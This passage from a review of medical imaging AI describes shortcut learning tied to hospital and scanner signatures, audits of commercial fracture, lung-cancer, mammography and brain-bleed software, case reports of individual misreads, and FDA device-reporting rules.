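Strong results on stored images do not rule out such problems. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from five services in the UK's National Health Service. The system's sensitivity was 54.1%, compared with 43.7% for the first human reader, and its specificity was only slightly lower than the reader's. The team then ran the system live at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, and found a shift that required a new threshold.

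### Slides that reveal their hospital

Laboratories stain tissue with different chemicals and protocols and scan it on different machines, so slides from the same hospital tend to look alike. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) examined ten pathology foundation models, which are large, general-purpose versions of the tile encoders described earlier. They used 2,000 tiles from five types of cancer and five source centres. A simple classifier given only the vectors from one encoder, Phikon-v2, identified the centre correctly 99% of the time and the cancer type 83% of the time.

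The team also traced how this causes mistakes. It classified each tile by finding the tiles with the most similar vectors and taking their most common cancer type. When the answer was wrong, the team checked where the misleading tiles had come from. For Phikon-v2, over 95% of the closest misleading tiles came from the same centre as the tile being classified, compared with the 20% expected by chance.

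A model can thus use the look of a hospital's slides as a shortcut, as pneumothorax models can use chest drains. *Hospital "Fingerprint" Helps AI Identify Misdiagnoses in Cancer Tissue*, from analytica-world, describes a model that classed a clearly malignant sample as healthy. The hospital it came from had sent almost only healthy samples, so the model had learned to associate that hospital with healthy tissue.

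*Towards robust foundation models for digital pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 20 encoders and 34 medical centres. For each tile, its robustness index counts neighbours of the same tissue class from another centre and neighbours of another class from the same centre. The index is the first count divided by the sum of the two, so it is 1 if only biology matters and falls below 0.5 if the centre matters more. Scores ranged from 0.463 to 0.877, according to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025).

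Newer work shows that developers can remove much of this signature. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) used slides of 46 human tissue types, prepared with 13 staining protocols and scanned on seven machines. Training made an encoder's vectors more similar for the same spot of tissue under two conditions and less similar for different spots. Across seven encoders, the robustness index rose from a range of 0.47–0.86 to 0.84–0.91. These figures somewhat overstate the improvement, because the team used the same index to decide when to stop training.

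Those slides also show how much the equipment matters by itself. The team tested whether each encoder could match a tile to the same spot, scanned on another machine, from among 256 candidates. The encoders succeeded 75% to 98% of the time before the extra training and over 99% afterwards. Across different stains, the rate rose from between 56% and 83% to between 88% and 93%. Matching across stains was harder partly because it required neighbouring slices of tissue, which do not contain exactly the same cells.

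Unfamiliar staining also affects the diagnosis of rare tumours. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation on the performance of pathology foundation models* compared seven models on 14 types of soft tissue tumour, and even the best lost 6–10% in accuracy on slides stained at other institutions. Adding a few outside slides to the classifier's training data removed much of the loss. This fix is practical for staining because any slide from the new laboratory shows its stain, but a laboratory that sees a tumour type once in five years has too few slides of it to do the same.

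### A disease that no training set contained

No model trained before the end of 2019 could have learned to recognise COVID-19. The disease often causes hazy patches in the lungs, so a model that flagged any abnormal chest X-ray might still have flagged those of COVID-19 patients. But a classifier that had to choose among previously known kinds of pneumonia would have given every COVID-19 patient a wrong diagnosis.

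Huang, Chaudhari and colleagues (2022) report in *Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* that researchers soon built many models for the new disease, but almost all failed to show any value. One reason was that models could rely on shortcuts. Very ill patients usually had their chest X-rays taken lying down, with the beam passing from front to back, while healthier patients stood and the beam passed from back to front. A model could therefore predict who was severely ill from the direction of the beam.

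Developers who didn't have enough images also merged collections from several hospitals. Suppose one hospital supplied 900 films of COVID-19 and 100 of other patients, and a second supplied the reverse. A model that recognised only the hospital, perhaps from a watermark, would be right on 90% of these films but useless at a third hospital.

The effects of the disease then changed. Huang and colleagues warn that a model trained to predict deaths among unvaccinated patients would greatly overestimate the risk once most people were vaccinated.

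COVID-19 is an imperfect guide to other diseases missing from the training data. Some COVID-19 models failed for reasons unrelated to the disease being new. For example, several radiology societies had advised against diagnosing COVID-19 from scans alone, so even an accurate model had little use. Hospitals also knew the disease was spreading, and within months they had thousands of scans to learn from. A patient with a rare disease missing from the training data arrives without warning, and the hospital may not see another case for years.

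### Telling an unusual patient from an unfamiliar scanner

A model may lose accuracy at a new hospital because the scanners, patients or labels differ, but most external validation studies report only the total loss. Scanning the same tissue on seven machines isolates the scanner's effect. *RadEdit* (2023) attempts something similar in radiology by editing images with a generative model, so that researchers can test changes in equipment, disease and anatomy separately. The realism of the edited images depends on the generative model, and such models are also trained mostly on typical patients.

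*Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) describes software that classifies a shift as a change in disease frequency, a change in the images, or both. This helps a hospital choose a remedy, since some methods that correct for a new scanner fail when the disease frequency has changed. But a change in the images could come from either a new scanner or unusual anatomy. A method that looks for shifts across a whole group of scans is also unlikely to detect a single unusual patient.

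Some studies break down results by patient characteristics. *An overview of the performance of AI in fracture detection in lumbar and thoracic spine radiographs* found that foreign material in a vertebra reduced the sensitivity and specificity of a commercial AI product.

A more basic limitation of external validation for atypical patients is that it measures how much performance changes between hospitals. A model that misses every horseshoe kidney at both the hospital where it was trained and the next one shows no drop in performance on those patients. Multicentre training data can make results for typical patients more stable while adding no more than a handful of cases of any one variant.

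The outside groups are usually too small to reveal the problem. Those in the review by Suleman and colleagues had between 120 and 1,247 cases. Horseshoe kidney occurs in 1 in 500 people, so even the largest group would include only two or three people with the condition.

Some atypical patients never enter the test. Castro and colleagues warn that selecting people by their anatomy, or dropping poor images, makes a dataset differ from the patients a hospital will see. Blum and colleagues, for instance, had to leave out 485 mammograms that the software could not process because of incomplete images or other technical reasons. In a screening programme, the women would still need someone to read those mammograms.

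## Product audits: which cases the software gets wrong

External validation measures how much accuracy a model loses at a new hospital, but usually doesn't show which cases it gets wrong. Auditors look for those cases by running a finished model on everyone scanned over some period, or on a sample of them, and comparing its output with the best available diagnosis. They then review each error and sort it by likely cause.

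*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes a procedure in which auditors write down, before testing, what the software is for and which mistakes would do the most harm. They then review every false positive and false negative, looking for shared features and surprising individual errors. If a feature keeps turning up, they label every patient in the test who has it, including those the model got right.

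Auditors can't calculate an error rate from a list of errors alone. They also need to know how many patients in the sample had each condition. Suppose brain tumours caused 16 of a product's false alarms for bleeding. If 20 patients in the sample had such a tumour, the product was wrong about 80% of them. If 200 did, it was wrong about 8%.

### A broken hip that should have been easy

In *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) audited a model that detects fractures at the top of the thigh bone. It was a research model, not a product on sale. They had trained it on 45,786 X-rays of single hips, 4,861 of which showed a fracture.

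On a test of 200 broken and 200 unbroken hips, the model had an AUC of 0.994, compared with 0.969 for five radiologists. Part of that lead came from the scoring, which counted a radiologist's "likely fracture" as no fracture. When the team counted it as a fracture, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985. At its alert threshold, the model missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm, an error rate of 2.5%.

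A radiologist then reviewed the ten errors and noticed that several of the hips had abnormal bone. The team searched all 400 X-rays for similar patients and found six. Each patient had either a severely deformed femoral head (the ball of the hip joint) or Paget's disease, in which the body breaks down and rebuilds bone too quickly, leaving it thick and coarse. The model was wrong on three of the six, missing two fractures and raising one false alarm. On the other 394 hips, its error rate was 1.8%.

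Three errors in six hips are compatible with a true error rate anywhere from 12% to 88%. But if the ten errors had fallen at random among the 400 hips, three or more would land in a given group of six only about once in 4,600 tries. The radiologist chose this group after looking at the errors, so the real odds are less extreme, but chance is still an unlikely explanation.

The most surprising error was a missed fracture in which the broken pieces had moved well out of place. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues examined it with heatmaps, which highlight the parts of an image that most influence the model's output. The model relied mainly on the inner edge of the femoral neck, the short bridge between the ball and the shaft. Radiologists check this edge too, because it forms part of Shenton's line, a smooth curve that a fracture often interrupts. In the missed case, the outer edge of the bone was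 clearly broken, but the pieces had lined up so that the inner side still showed a plausible curve. The heatmaps often did not highlight breaks in the outer edge, even when the model got the diagnosis right. The team cautions that such heatmaps have known flaws and that a single error is weak evidence.

Their explanation does show how a case that is obvious to a doctor can be unfamiliar to a model. A doctor knows what a whole hip looks like, so one that looks very different stands out. According to Liu and colleagues, 60–70% of human errors in medical imaging are failures of perception, in which the reader misses a finding because, for example, it is faint or they stopped searching after finding something else. A model's errors depend more on how closely the image resembles its training examples, and a dramatic injury can resemble them less than a faint one.

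Severe displacement was not rare, as it was present in 74 of the 200 test fractures. The model's AUC for both moderately and severely displaced fractures was 1.000, higher than the radiologists'. The way the pieces had lined up in this fracture may have been rare. A near-perfect AUC does not rule out such a miss, since a fracture can rank above almost every unbroken hip and still fall below the alert threshold.

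The hip audit also found a threshold problem like the one with the mammography machines. On 81 X-rays from Stanford, the model's AUC was still 0.980, but its sensitivity at the original threshold fell from 95.5% to 75.0%. To get it back above 95%, the team had to lower the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001.

### Cancers too large for a nodule detector

*Evaluating the performance of artificial intelligence software for lung nodule detection* (Maiter, Hocking and colleagues, 2023) reports an audit of a Samsung product on 5,722 consecutive chest X-rays that family doctors requested at a hospital in Sheffield, England, in 2020 and 2021. Specialists diagnosed cancer in 92 of the patients. The software detected 60.9% of the cancers with a specificity of 83.3%. The radiologists, working without its output, flagged 66.3% with a specificity of 98.0%.

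The team's analysis of the errors covers 34 missed cancers. The published sensitivity implies 36, but in the other two the software had probably marked the wrong place. A chest radiologist who looked at the X-rays again could see 22 of the 34. Fourteen of those 22 included a mass (a growth more than 30 mm across), and only three included nodules, which are smaller spots. In others, the tumour had made part of the lung collapse or fluid had gathered around the lung.

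Maiter and colleagues define a nodule as smaller than 30 mm. They describe the software as an aid to finding nodules and say it had not been trained on masses. By that definition, most of the visible cancers it missed were outside its intended use. A doctor could easily overlook this limit and expect a tool that marks a suspicious 15 mm spot to mark a 50 mm one too. But the limit doesn't explain all of the poor performance. The software's sensitivity was only 54.5% for suspicious nodules that radiologists had reported, which it was meant to find.

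The software raised 943 false alarms, about 17 for every cancer it found. Normal or variant anatomy, such as the ends of the first ribs, which radiologists readily dismiss, contributed to 69.9% of them. The software also marked a nipple, a pacemaker, a breast implant and an old rib fracture. If every flagged patient had had a CT scan, the software would have led to 999 scans that found 56 cancers, compared with 171 scans and 61 cancers for the radiologists' reports.

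The training data are a likely reason. The developers used 17,210 X-rays from one South Korean hospital, and each was either normal or showed a cancerous nodule. A healed rib fracture is neither, so the model had little chance to learn that it is harmless. Maiter and colleagues also suggest that the "normal" X-rays may have varied too little, or that British patients differ from Korean ones. Their audit can't distinguish between these explanations.

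### Breast cancers in dense tissue and unusual places

Woo and colleagues (2025) ran commercial software on the mammograms of 1,082 women already known to have invasive breast cancer. The software missed 154 of their 1,097 cancers, or 14%. Breast360's *Study Identifies Factors that Lead to AI-missed Breast Cancers* reports that 95 of the 154 (61.7%) were actionable, meaning radiologists judged that the mammogram showed enough to justify further tests.

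The missed cancers were more often small, low-grade and in younger women. *How Well Does AI Detect Invasive Breast Cancers?*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that the miss rate was highest for hormone receptor-positive cancers. These make up about 70% of all breast cancers, so rarity can't explain the result. It may be because they often have subtler signs than other types. The most common reason for an actionable miss was that dense breast tissue overlapped the tumour, making it harder to see.

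The second most common reason, the tumour's location, is closer to atypical disease. Breast cancers usually occur in the mammary zone, but these tumours lay outside it, mostly in the layer of fat behind the gland or in the area under the nipple. A model that has learned where cancers usually are may give too little weight to a suspicious shadow elsewhere. But tumours in these places may also be harder to see, and the study did not test the two explanations separately.

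Radiologists had found roughly 100 of the 154 cancers that the software missed, and had missed the rest. Every woman in the study had cancer, so it gives no false alarm rate.

### What head CT software mistakes for blood

*Performance of AI vs radiology residents in the detection of intracranial hemorrhage* (Pedrini, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2026) audited a triage product from Aidoc at Geneva's university hospital. The researchers ran it on 2,153 consecutive emergency head scans, 331 of which showed bleeding, without showing the doctors its output. The software had a sensitivity of 84.0% and a specificity of 94.4%, compared with 96.4% and 99.6% for the radiology residents, the doctors in training who wrote the first reports.

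Two audits of a competing product, qER, also sorted its false alarms by cause. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* (Pettet, West and colleagues, 2024) covered a random sample of 1,315 urgent scans from 44 UK hospitals. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* (Mabit, Lepoittevin and colleagues, 2025) covered 682 scans of patients with head injuries in Poitiers, France.

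| Cause of false alarm | Pedrini and colleagues (Aidoc) | Pettet and colleagues (qER) | Mabit and colleagues (qER) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thickened or dense membranes | 35 | 1 | not listed |
| Tumours and other dense masses | 16 | 15 | 7 |
| Image artefacts | 16 | 21 | 9 |
| Calcification | 10 | 14 | 16 |
| Blood vessels | 10 | 12 | 6 |
| Other or unknown | 14 | 6 | 8 |
| Total | 101 | 69 | 46 |

Between 27% and 42% of the alerts in these audits were false. The mix of causes differs between audits, partly because the products and patients differ and partly because each team used its own categories. But most of the causes are bright on CT, as fresh blood is, including calcium, many tumours, and the membranes and veins listed in the table.

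The bleeds that the Geneva software missed fit the same pattern. Blood darkens on CT as it ages. The software found only 2 of 8 chronic subdural haematomas (old collections of blood under the brain's outer membrane), while the residents found all 8. The model seems to have learned to recognise blood largely by its brightness, although 8 patients are too few to estimate its sensitivity reliably.

The software missed 19 fresh subdural bleeds that were 2–5 mm thick. Most lay along the folds of membrane that separate parts of the brain. Thickening of these folds also caused 35 false alarms. A thin bright line there can be either blood or membrane.

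When a tumour triggers a false bleeding alert in triage, the patient may still benefit from an earlier reading. But the alert could do harm if a clinician acts on it before a radiologist has looked at the scan. Pedrini and colleagues point out that a mistaken diagnosis of bleeding can lead doctors to withhold clot-dissolving drugs from someone with a stroke.

The software missed 53 bleeds, of which the residents found 47, and the residents missed 12, of which the software found six. Rechecking every scan that the software flagged and the resident called clear could have reduced the residents' misses from 12 to six, but it would have meant checking about 100 false alarms. One of the six bleeds that the software found was left over from an operation, so the software does not always fail on scans that show changes after surgery.

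In Poitiers, junior residents working night shifts without the software missed 3 of 21 bleeds. The software missed 2, and it caught 2 of the 3 that the residents missed. The numbers are small, but the contrast with Geneva suggests that the value of a second check depends on how good the first reader is.

### Old fractures, growing bones and trapped air

Most of the bleeds that qER missed were small. The UK auditors judged none of its 16 misses significant, and 10 of the 11 in Poitiers were in the mildest category of a severity scale. Faint findings like these are difficult for people too. Other errors involve findings that a doctor can see but that lack the features the software has learned to associate with them.

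*Artificial intelligence-based detection of paediatric appendicular skeletal fractures* (2023) tested BoneView, a commercial fracture detector, on children's X-rays. Its sensitivity for forearm fractures was 92.9%, but it missed nearly all bowing fractures, in which a child's soft bone bends without visibly breaking and leaves no fracture line to detect. The software found 1 of 11 bowing fractures in the radius and none of 7 in the ulna, the other forearm bone. These misses barely affected the overall figure because the X-rays showed 1,137 forearm fractures in all, which makes this another example of hidden stratification.

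The same product did badly on infants with inflicted injuries. Its training data included few infants. In *Developing an artificial intelligence tool for detecting fractures of child abuse* (2026), its sensitivity was 46.1% in a group of 16 infants with 75 fractures. It also gave no result for 61 of their 367 images.

Children's normal anatomy causes false alarms as well. Their bones have growth plates, bands of cartilage that look like dark gaps on an X-ray. *Real-life benefit of artificial intelligence-based fracture detection in a pediatric emergency department* (2025) found that growth plates accounted for more than half of a product's false positives.

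In adults, fracture-detection software can mistake an old fracture for a new one. A 2026 audit by Bruun and Müller covered 2,783 consecutive patients at seven Danish hospitals. The software had a specificity of 88% overall but 57% in patients with old fractures. It also did poorly on the short, irregular bones of the wrist and foot, though there were few fractures in each. Its accuracy held up in most of the other groups, including patients with metal, plaster casts and worn joints. An unusual X-ray is therefore not enough to cause an error. Old fractures cause more trouble than metal plates because they resemble the fractures the software is meant to detect.

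In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, Nakamura, Wada and colleagues (2026) tested the software on X-rays of patients in Tokyo who were lying down, using CT to establish who had a collapsed lung (pneumothorax). The software detected 97.4% of large pneumothoraces and 44.9% of small ones. The only large one it missed was loculated, meaning the air was trapped in a pocket instead of spreading around the lung. Ten of its 19 false alarms came from folds of skin, whose edges can look like the edge of a collapsed lung.

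This audit also found no sign that the software depended on the chest drain shortcut. Drains were present in 45% of the pneumothoraces it detected and 42% of those it missed. The software was more likely to detect a pneumothorax in patients with chronic lung disease, even after the team adjusted for the amount of air.

### Who is left out, and who decides what is correct

Some audits exclude the patients most likely to be atypical. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues removed 18,981 of 69,344 hips (27%) because they contained metal from earlier surgery, reasoning that fractures in such hips are a distinct kind of injury. That is sensible for a model not meant to read them, but the 2.5% error rate doesn't cover these patients, and published case reports describe two postoperative patients whose scans were misread by software. *Improving traumatic fracture detection on radiographs with artificial intelligence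 support* (Bachmann, Gunes and colleagues, 2024) tested a commercial fracture detector but left out X-rays with implants or casts and images of poor quality. Maiter and colleagues excluded nobody, which may be one reason their results look much worse.

These audits are also mostly retrospective. The auditors compared the software's output on existing hospital scans with the diagnoses on record. This is a good way to find errors, but it seldom shows whether an error would have changed a patient's treatment.

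Each audit also describes one version of a product. Pedrini and colleagues tested version 1.0 of the Aidoc software, and Maiter and colleagues tested version 1.0 of Samsung's. An update may have fixed some of the faults they found or introduced others. The two qER audits tested different versions on different patients, so either difference could explain why their results differ.

The most serious limitation for atypical disease is the reference standard, the diagnosis that auditors treat as correct. In Geneva, this was the senior radiologist's final report, and nobody followed up the patients whose report differed from the software's result. In the UK, only one auditor reviewed each scan, already knowing the software's answer, and some of the study's authors worked for the vendor.

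In a study by Mabit and colleagues, two radiologists who did not know the software's results reviewed all 682 scans and found three errors in the final reports, one missed bleed and two reported bleeds that were not there. The software had been right about all three, but an audit that relied on those reports would have counted them as software errors. At the same rate, about 9 of the 2,153 final reports in Geneva would be wrong, far too few to account for the software's 154 errors there.

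Errors in the reference standard are probably not spread evenly, though, because rare diseases that look like common ones are more likely to fool the radiologist who writes the report. Later evidence helps. For example, surgeons had confirmed 91% of the hip fractures in the set from which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues drew their test. Maiter and colleagues relied on cancer diagnoses, but their search of the records ended six months after the last X-ray. If a patient in Sheffield had the form of lung cancer that resembles pneumonia, and doctors recognised it only after the search ended, the researchers would have counted the patient as free of cancer. If the software had marked the tumour, they would have counted that as one of the software's 943 false alarms.

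## Case reports: single patients the software misread

In a case report, doctors describe one patient or a few in detail, usually because something surprised them. Audits count errors across hundreds of patients and rarely follow any one of them, so a case report can explain an error that an audit would list only as "other or unknown".

### Two brain scans after surgery

*False Positives in Artificial Intelligence Prioritization Software for Intracranial Hemorrhage Identification* (Cardoso, Adly and colleagues, 2023) reports that an Aidoc triage product flagged the head CTs of two patients in Miami for acute bleeding.

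One patient was a 69-year-old man with a tumour of the pituitary, a gland at the base of the brain. Surgeons removed the tumour through his nose and ordered a CT to check the site. The software flagged the scan and highlighted a bright area where the surgeons had worked. A radiologist found packing material and some blood from the operation there, but no active bleeding.

The radiologist also found a little blood, fresh or ageing, in the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces deeper in the brain. The software had not detected it. An audit that recorded only whether each scan contained blood and whether the software flagged that scan might have counted this alert as correct.

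The other patient was an 18-year-old man with an aggressive tumour in the pons, part of the brainstem. Fluid was building up in his brain, so surgeons inserted a shunt to drain it. The software flagged the CT that followed because of a bright spot at the back of the pons. The radiologist judged that the spot was probably densely packed tumour cells, and an MRI supported that reading.

Cardoso and colleagues present both as postoperative false alarms, but the 18-year-old's operation may not have caused his. The surgeons had put the shunt elsewhere in the brain, and he already had the tumour before the operation. Running the software on a preoperative scan could have shown whether the operation was responsible.

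The report describes no injury to either man. Cardoso and colleagues count the 18-year-old's MRI as an extra test caused by the false alarm, though doctors would probably have ordered one anyway for a patient whose brain tumour seemed to be growing.

### A collapsed lung on the wrong side

An 81-year-old man in Italy had a chest X-ray after doctors implanted a pacemaker on his left side. Software marked a pneumothorax at the top of his right lung. The doctors doubted the finding but ordered more imaging and reassessed him, and found no pneumothorax. Fulvio Cacciapuoti and colleagues published the case in *Emergency Radiology*. RT Medical, a medical imaging vendor, summarised the case from a news article and does not name the product.

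The side matters because doctors implant a pacemaker by putting a needle into a vein under the collarbone, and the needle sometimes punctures the lung on that side. RT Medical puts the risk at 1% to 2%. Suppose the software's mark had a likelihood ratio of 14, like that of the pneumothorax model discussed earlier. On the left, a prior probability of 1.5% would rise to 18%. On the right, a prior of 1 in 2,000 (an invented figure) would rise to only 0.7%. The software had no record of the operation, so it could not account for this difference.

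The extra imaging was still reasonable because in rare cases a pacemaker lead pierces the heart wall and injures the right lung, even when doctors inserted it from the left.

RT Medical lists several things that can look like a pneumothorax at the top of a lung, but does not establish which one misled the software. A skin fold is one candidate. Radiopaedia, an online library of radiology cases, shows one on the right side of another patient with a new pacemaker. Such a fold can form when a technologist slides the X-ray cassette behind someone lying down and pushes up loose skin. The edge of a fold may run beyond the chest cavity, which the edge of a collapsed lung cannot do. People also mistake skin folds for a pneumothorax, and Park, Kim and colleagues (2024) describe a case in a trauma patient in Korea in *Misinterpretation of a skin fold artifact as pneumothorax on the chest x-ray*.

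### Bleeds and cancers the software missed

For *Rogue AI*, Young, Tan and colleagues (2024) ran a product called RapidAI on 140 randomly chosen head scans from a New York hospital. They compared its output with the radiologists' findings and picked five disagreements to describe.

In the most worrying case, the software read a scan as normal when the patient had subdural haematomas on both sides of the brain. The blood had been there for days and had darkened to about the same shade as brain tissue. Blood on both sides also removes a useful clue, a difference between the left and right halves of the brain. The Geneva audit found a similar weakness with old blood in a different product.

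Another patient had a blocked artery on the right side of the neck, and surgeons had connected a scalp artery to a brain artery to bypass it. The bypass increased the density of blood vessels on the right, which made the left side look sparse by comparison. The software reported reduced vessel density on the left, but the radiologists found no real reduction there. Young and colleagues warn that such an error could lead to a risky and unnecessary procedure.

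Contrast also explains why the software falsely reported bleeding in a patient whose brain had swollen after going without oxygen. The swollen tissue was darker than normal, so the fluid spaces around it looked bright. Young and colleagues ran the software on stored scans and did not describe what happened to the patients afterwards.

A cancer can also be missed because it looks harmless. Medical Xpress' *AI can help rule out abnormal pathology on chest X-rays* (2024) shows the X-ray of a 67-year-old woman with a tumour that resembled a pleural plaque, a usually harmless thickening of the lung's lining. The radiologist reported it and referred her for a CT. The researchers tried the software at three thresholds, and it missed the tumour at the one labelled 98.0% but not at those labelled 99.0% and 99.9%.

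The closest pathology example is part of a larger study, *Artificial intelligence-assisted prostate cancer diagnosis for reduced use of immunohistochemistry*. At its original threshold, before the researchers adjusted it to favour sensitivity, the model classed three slides from one hospital as benign when they contained high-grade cancer. The tissue was crushed and folded in places, and the cancers did not look like the usual kind of prostate cancer. The pathologists who first diagnosed them had ordered an extra stain to confirm that the cancer came from the prostate.

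Both software and pathologists have missed cancer beneath a normal surface layer. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* describes a model that missed an invasive cancer of this kind. In *Clinically applicable histopathological diagnosis system for gastric cancer detection using deep learning*, a different model marked a few scattered tumour cells that a pathologist had overlooked under the normal lining of a stomach.

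### Patients whom the software helped

*Clinical Implementation of an Artificial Intelligence Tool in the Detection and Management* (Hunter, Pierce and colleagues, 2023) describes three patients with COVID-19 in whom software flagged a real pneumothorax. The software, GE HealthCare's Critical Care Suite, runs on a portable X-ray machine.

A 23-year-old woman had an emergency caesarean while severely ill, and her lungs then failed. On her 16th day in intensive care, the software flagged a routine X-ray that nobody had marked as urgent. A radiologist confirmed a new pneumothorax and told her doctors within the hour, and they inserted a chest drain. A later X-ray showed that the pneumothorax had almost gone. She died on day 34 after developing septic shock. A 76-year-old woman also got a drain after the software flagged small pneumothoraces at the tops of both lungs, but she died of other complications.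 In a 61-year-old man, the software flagged known pneumothoraces that were getting worse. He had surgery two days later and eventually went home.

Hunter and colleagues point out that pneumothorax is uncommon in COVID-19, so doctors often don't suspect it, and a routine film may go unread for hours. Ignoring the patient's history put the software at a disadvantage after the pacemaker operation, but it may have helped with these patients, because their history gave doctors little reason to hurry.

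The team found the three patients by searching saved cases, so the series does not show how often the software misses a pneumothorax. AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists spot pneumothorax faster on ICU chest x-rays* covers a much larger study, presented by one of the same doctors, in which sensitivity was 60.4%.

### A heart attack that was not one

Unusual anatomy also misleads doctors who aren't using imaging AI. *A Mirror-Image Heartache* (Bassi and Mohamad, 2025) describes a fit 30-year-old man who developed chest pain at the gym. His electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, was abnormal. His blood level of troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, was 54 ng/L, when it should be below 14. Doctors began treating him for a suspected heart attack with two drugs to prevent clots and a third to widen his blood vessels.

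Before any invasive tests, specialists examined him again and felt his heartbeat on the right side of his chest. An X-ray and ultrasound showed that he had undiagnosed situs inversus. Staff had placed the ECG's chest electrodes for a heart on the left. When they moved the electrodes to the right, the pattern became normal. Three hours after the first blood test, his troponin was 51, without the clear rise or fall that a heart attack would have caused. The doctors stopped the drugs and sent him home with painkillers for a strained chest wall.

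His anatomy explained the ECG but not the troponin, which Bassi and Mohamad attribute to hard exercise. His father and grandfather had had heart attacks, so it was reasonable to suspect one. During the first examination, a doctor had listened in the usual places and recorded normal heart sounds.

### What one patient can establish

One well-documented patient is enough to prove that an error can happen. The Miami report, for example, shows that surgical packing can trigger a bleeding alert. *CARE guidelines for case reports* (2017) lists early signals of harm among the main things a good report can provide. When reports from different hospitals describe similar errors, auditors have a reason to test for them. A review described in AuntMinnie's *How imaging AI developers can avoid pitfalls when testing algorithms* lists anatomical variants, changes after surgery and medical devices as known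 sources of error.

A case report can also suggest why the software failed, but the explanation is often a guess. Young and colleagues reached theirs by discussing the scans with experienced neuroradiologists. Software is easier to test than a drug, because a team can rerun the same version on the same image with one thing changed. For the 69-year-old, a team could digitally remove the packing from the image and see whether the alert disappeared. The 67-year-old woman's case came close to such a test, since only the threshold changed and the software's output changed with it.

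A patient's outcome after an error may be unrelated to the error. Mabit and colleagues report that two patients whose bleeds the software missed in the Poitiers audit later died in hospital. One, a 95-year-old woman, had a massive stroke caused by a blocked artery, and the other, aged 101, died of a complication of COVID-19. The software also missed a bleed in an 83-year-old, who spent four days under observation and went home without needing treatment.

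A case report, like an audit's list of errors, cannot establish an error rate. The two false alarms in Miami could have come from 20 postoperative scans or from 2,000. Cardoso and colleagues cite research in which postoperative patients accounted for up to 24% of false alarms, but that figure also doesn't show how often postoperative scans cause false alarms.

### Why misses seldom reach print

The false alarms in Miami and Italy were discovered during ordinary care. Young and colleagues found the missed subdural haematomas only by comparing the software's output with radiologists' findings on 140 scans, and the missed tumours were also found in studies.

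A false alarm gives a doctor a message or a mark to check, which takes minutes, but a miss produces no alert. If the radiologist finds a bleed that the software missed, the patient gets the right diagnosis and nobody has much reason to check the software's output. If the radiologist misses it too, there may be no sign of an error until the patient gets worse. Medical Xpress shows a 49-year-old woman's broken rib that the software missed at every threshold and the radiology report also missed. Researchers found it only because they were checking both.

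The Geneva audit found 101 false alarms and 53 misses, or about two to one. If doctors there had noticed every false alarm but only one miss in ten, they would have known of 101 false alarms and about five misses, or about twenty to one. Published cases could be even more lopsided, because someone also has to write them up. Purkayastha, Trivedi and Gichoya (2020), in *Failures Hiding in Success for Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, argue that most failures of radiology AI surface through personal experience, tweets and blog posts.

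### What a useful report would record

*CARE-radiology statement explanation and elaboration* (2024) offers general guidance on writing up radiology cases. When software misread the scan, other hospitals also need enough detail to check whether their own software would make the same error.

| What to record | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Product and version | An update may have fixed the fault or introduced it |
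| Settings, including the alert threshold | The 67-year-old's tumour was missed at one threshold and found at two others |
| Exact output, with any score and marked area | The highlighted area showed that the 69-year-old's alert concerned the surgical site and not his ventricles |
| Clinical context, and whether the software received it | A pneumothorax on the right is much less likely after a pacemaker operation on the left |
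| Final diagnosis, how doctors confirmed it, and what they did | An MRI supported the radiologist's reading of the 18-year-old's scan |
| Whether the case was within the intended use | The answer affects who should fix the problem, and how |

Cardoso, Young, Hunter and their colleagues all name the product they used, but none gives its version or alert threshold. A hospital with the same product therefore can't tell whether its copy has the same fault.

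A tool's intended use is easy to overlook. The researchers who tested the chest X-ray software at three thresholds were using a commercial tool off-label, according to an article of the same title from the Radiological Society of North America. In *Generalizability of a biopsy-trained artificial intelligence algorithm to TURP and HoLEP specimens*, researchers took a model trained on prostate needle biopsies and tested it on tissue that surgeons had removed to relieve an enlarged prostate. It missed two cancers, but both were small and looked nearly normal, so it might have missed them in a biopsy too. A laboratory can stop using the model on surgical tissue if it fails only there, but if it also misses such cancers in biopsies, the developer needs to improve it or warn its users.

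## FDA reports and recalls: what they reveal and miss

Doctors publish case reports voluntarily, but US law requires companies and hospitals to report some of the harm that medical devices may have caused (Code of Federal Regulations, title 21, part 803, or 21 CFR 803). These device reports go into MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), the FDA's public database, which contains remarkably few cases of AI misreading a scan.

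### Who must report, and when

A manufacturer must report to the FDA when it learns that one of its devices may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that caused no harm if the same malfunction would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again. According to Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, most reports are due within 30 days, but the limit is five days if the manufacturer has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. Both user errors and device faults can make an event reportable.

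Other parties have narrower duties, which the FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* sets out.

| Who | Must report to the FDA | Must report to the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if repeated | Does not apply |
| Importer | Deaths and serious injuries | Deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions |
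| Hospital or similar facility | Deaths | Deaths and serious injuries |
| Individual doctor or patient | Nothing, but may report voluntarily | Nothing |

A hospital does not have to tell anyone about a malfunction that harmed nobody, such as software missing a bleed that the radiologist then finds. The manufacturer might have to report the miss, but only if it learns of it.

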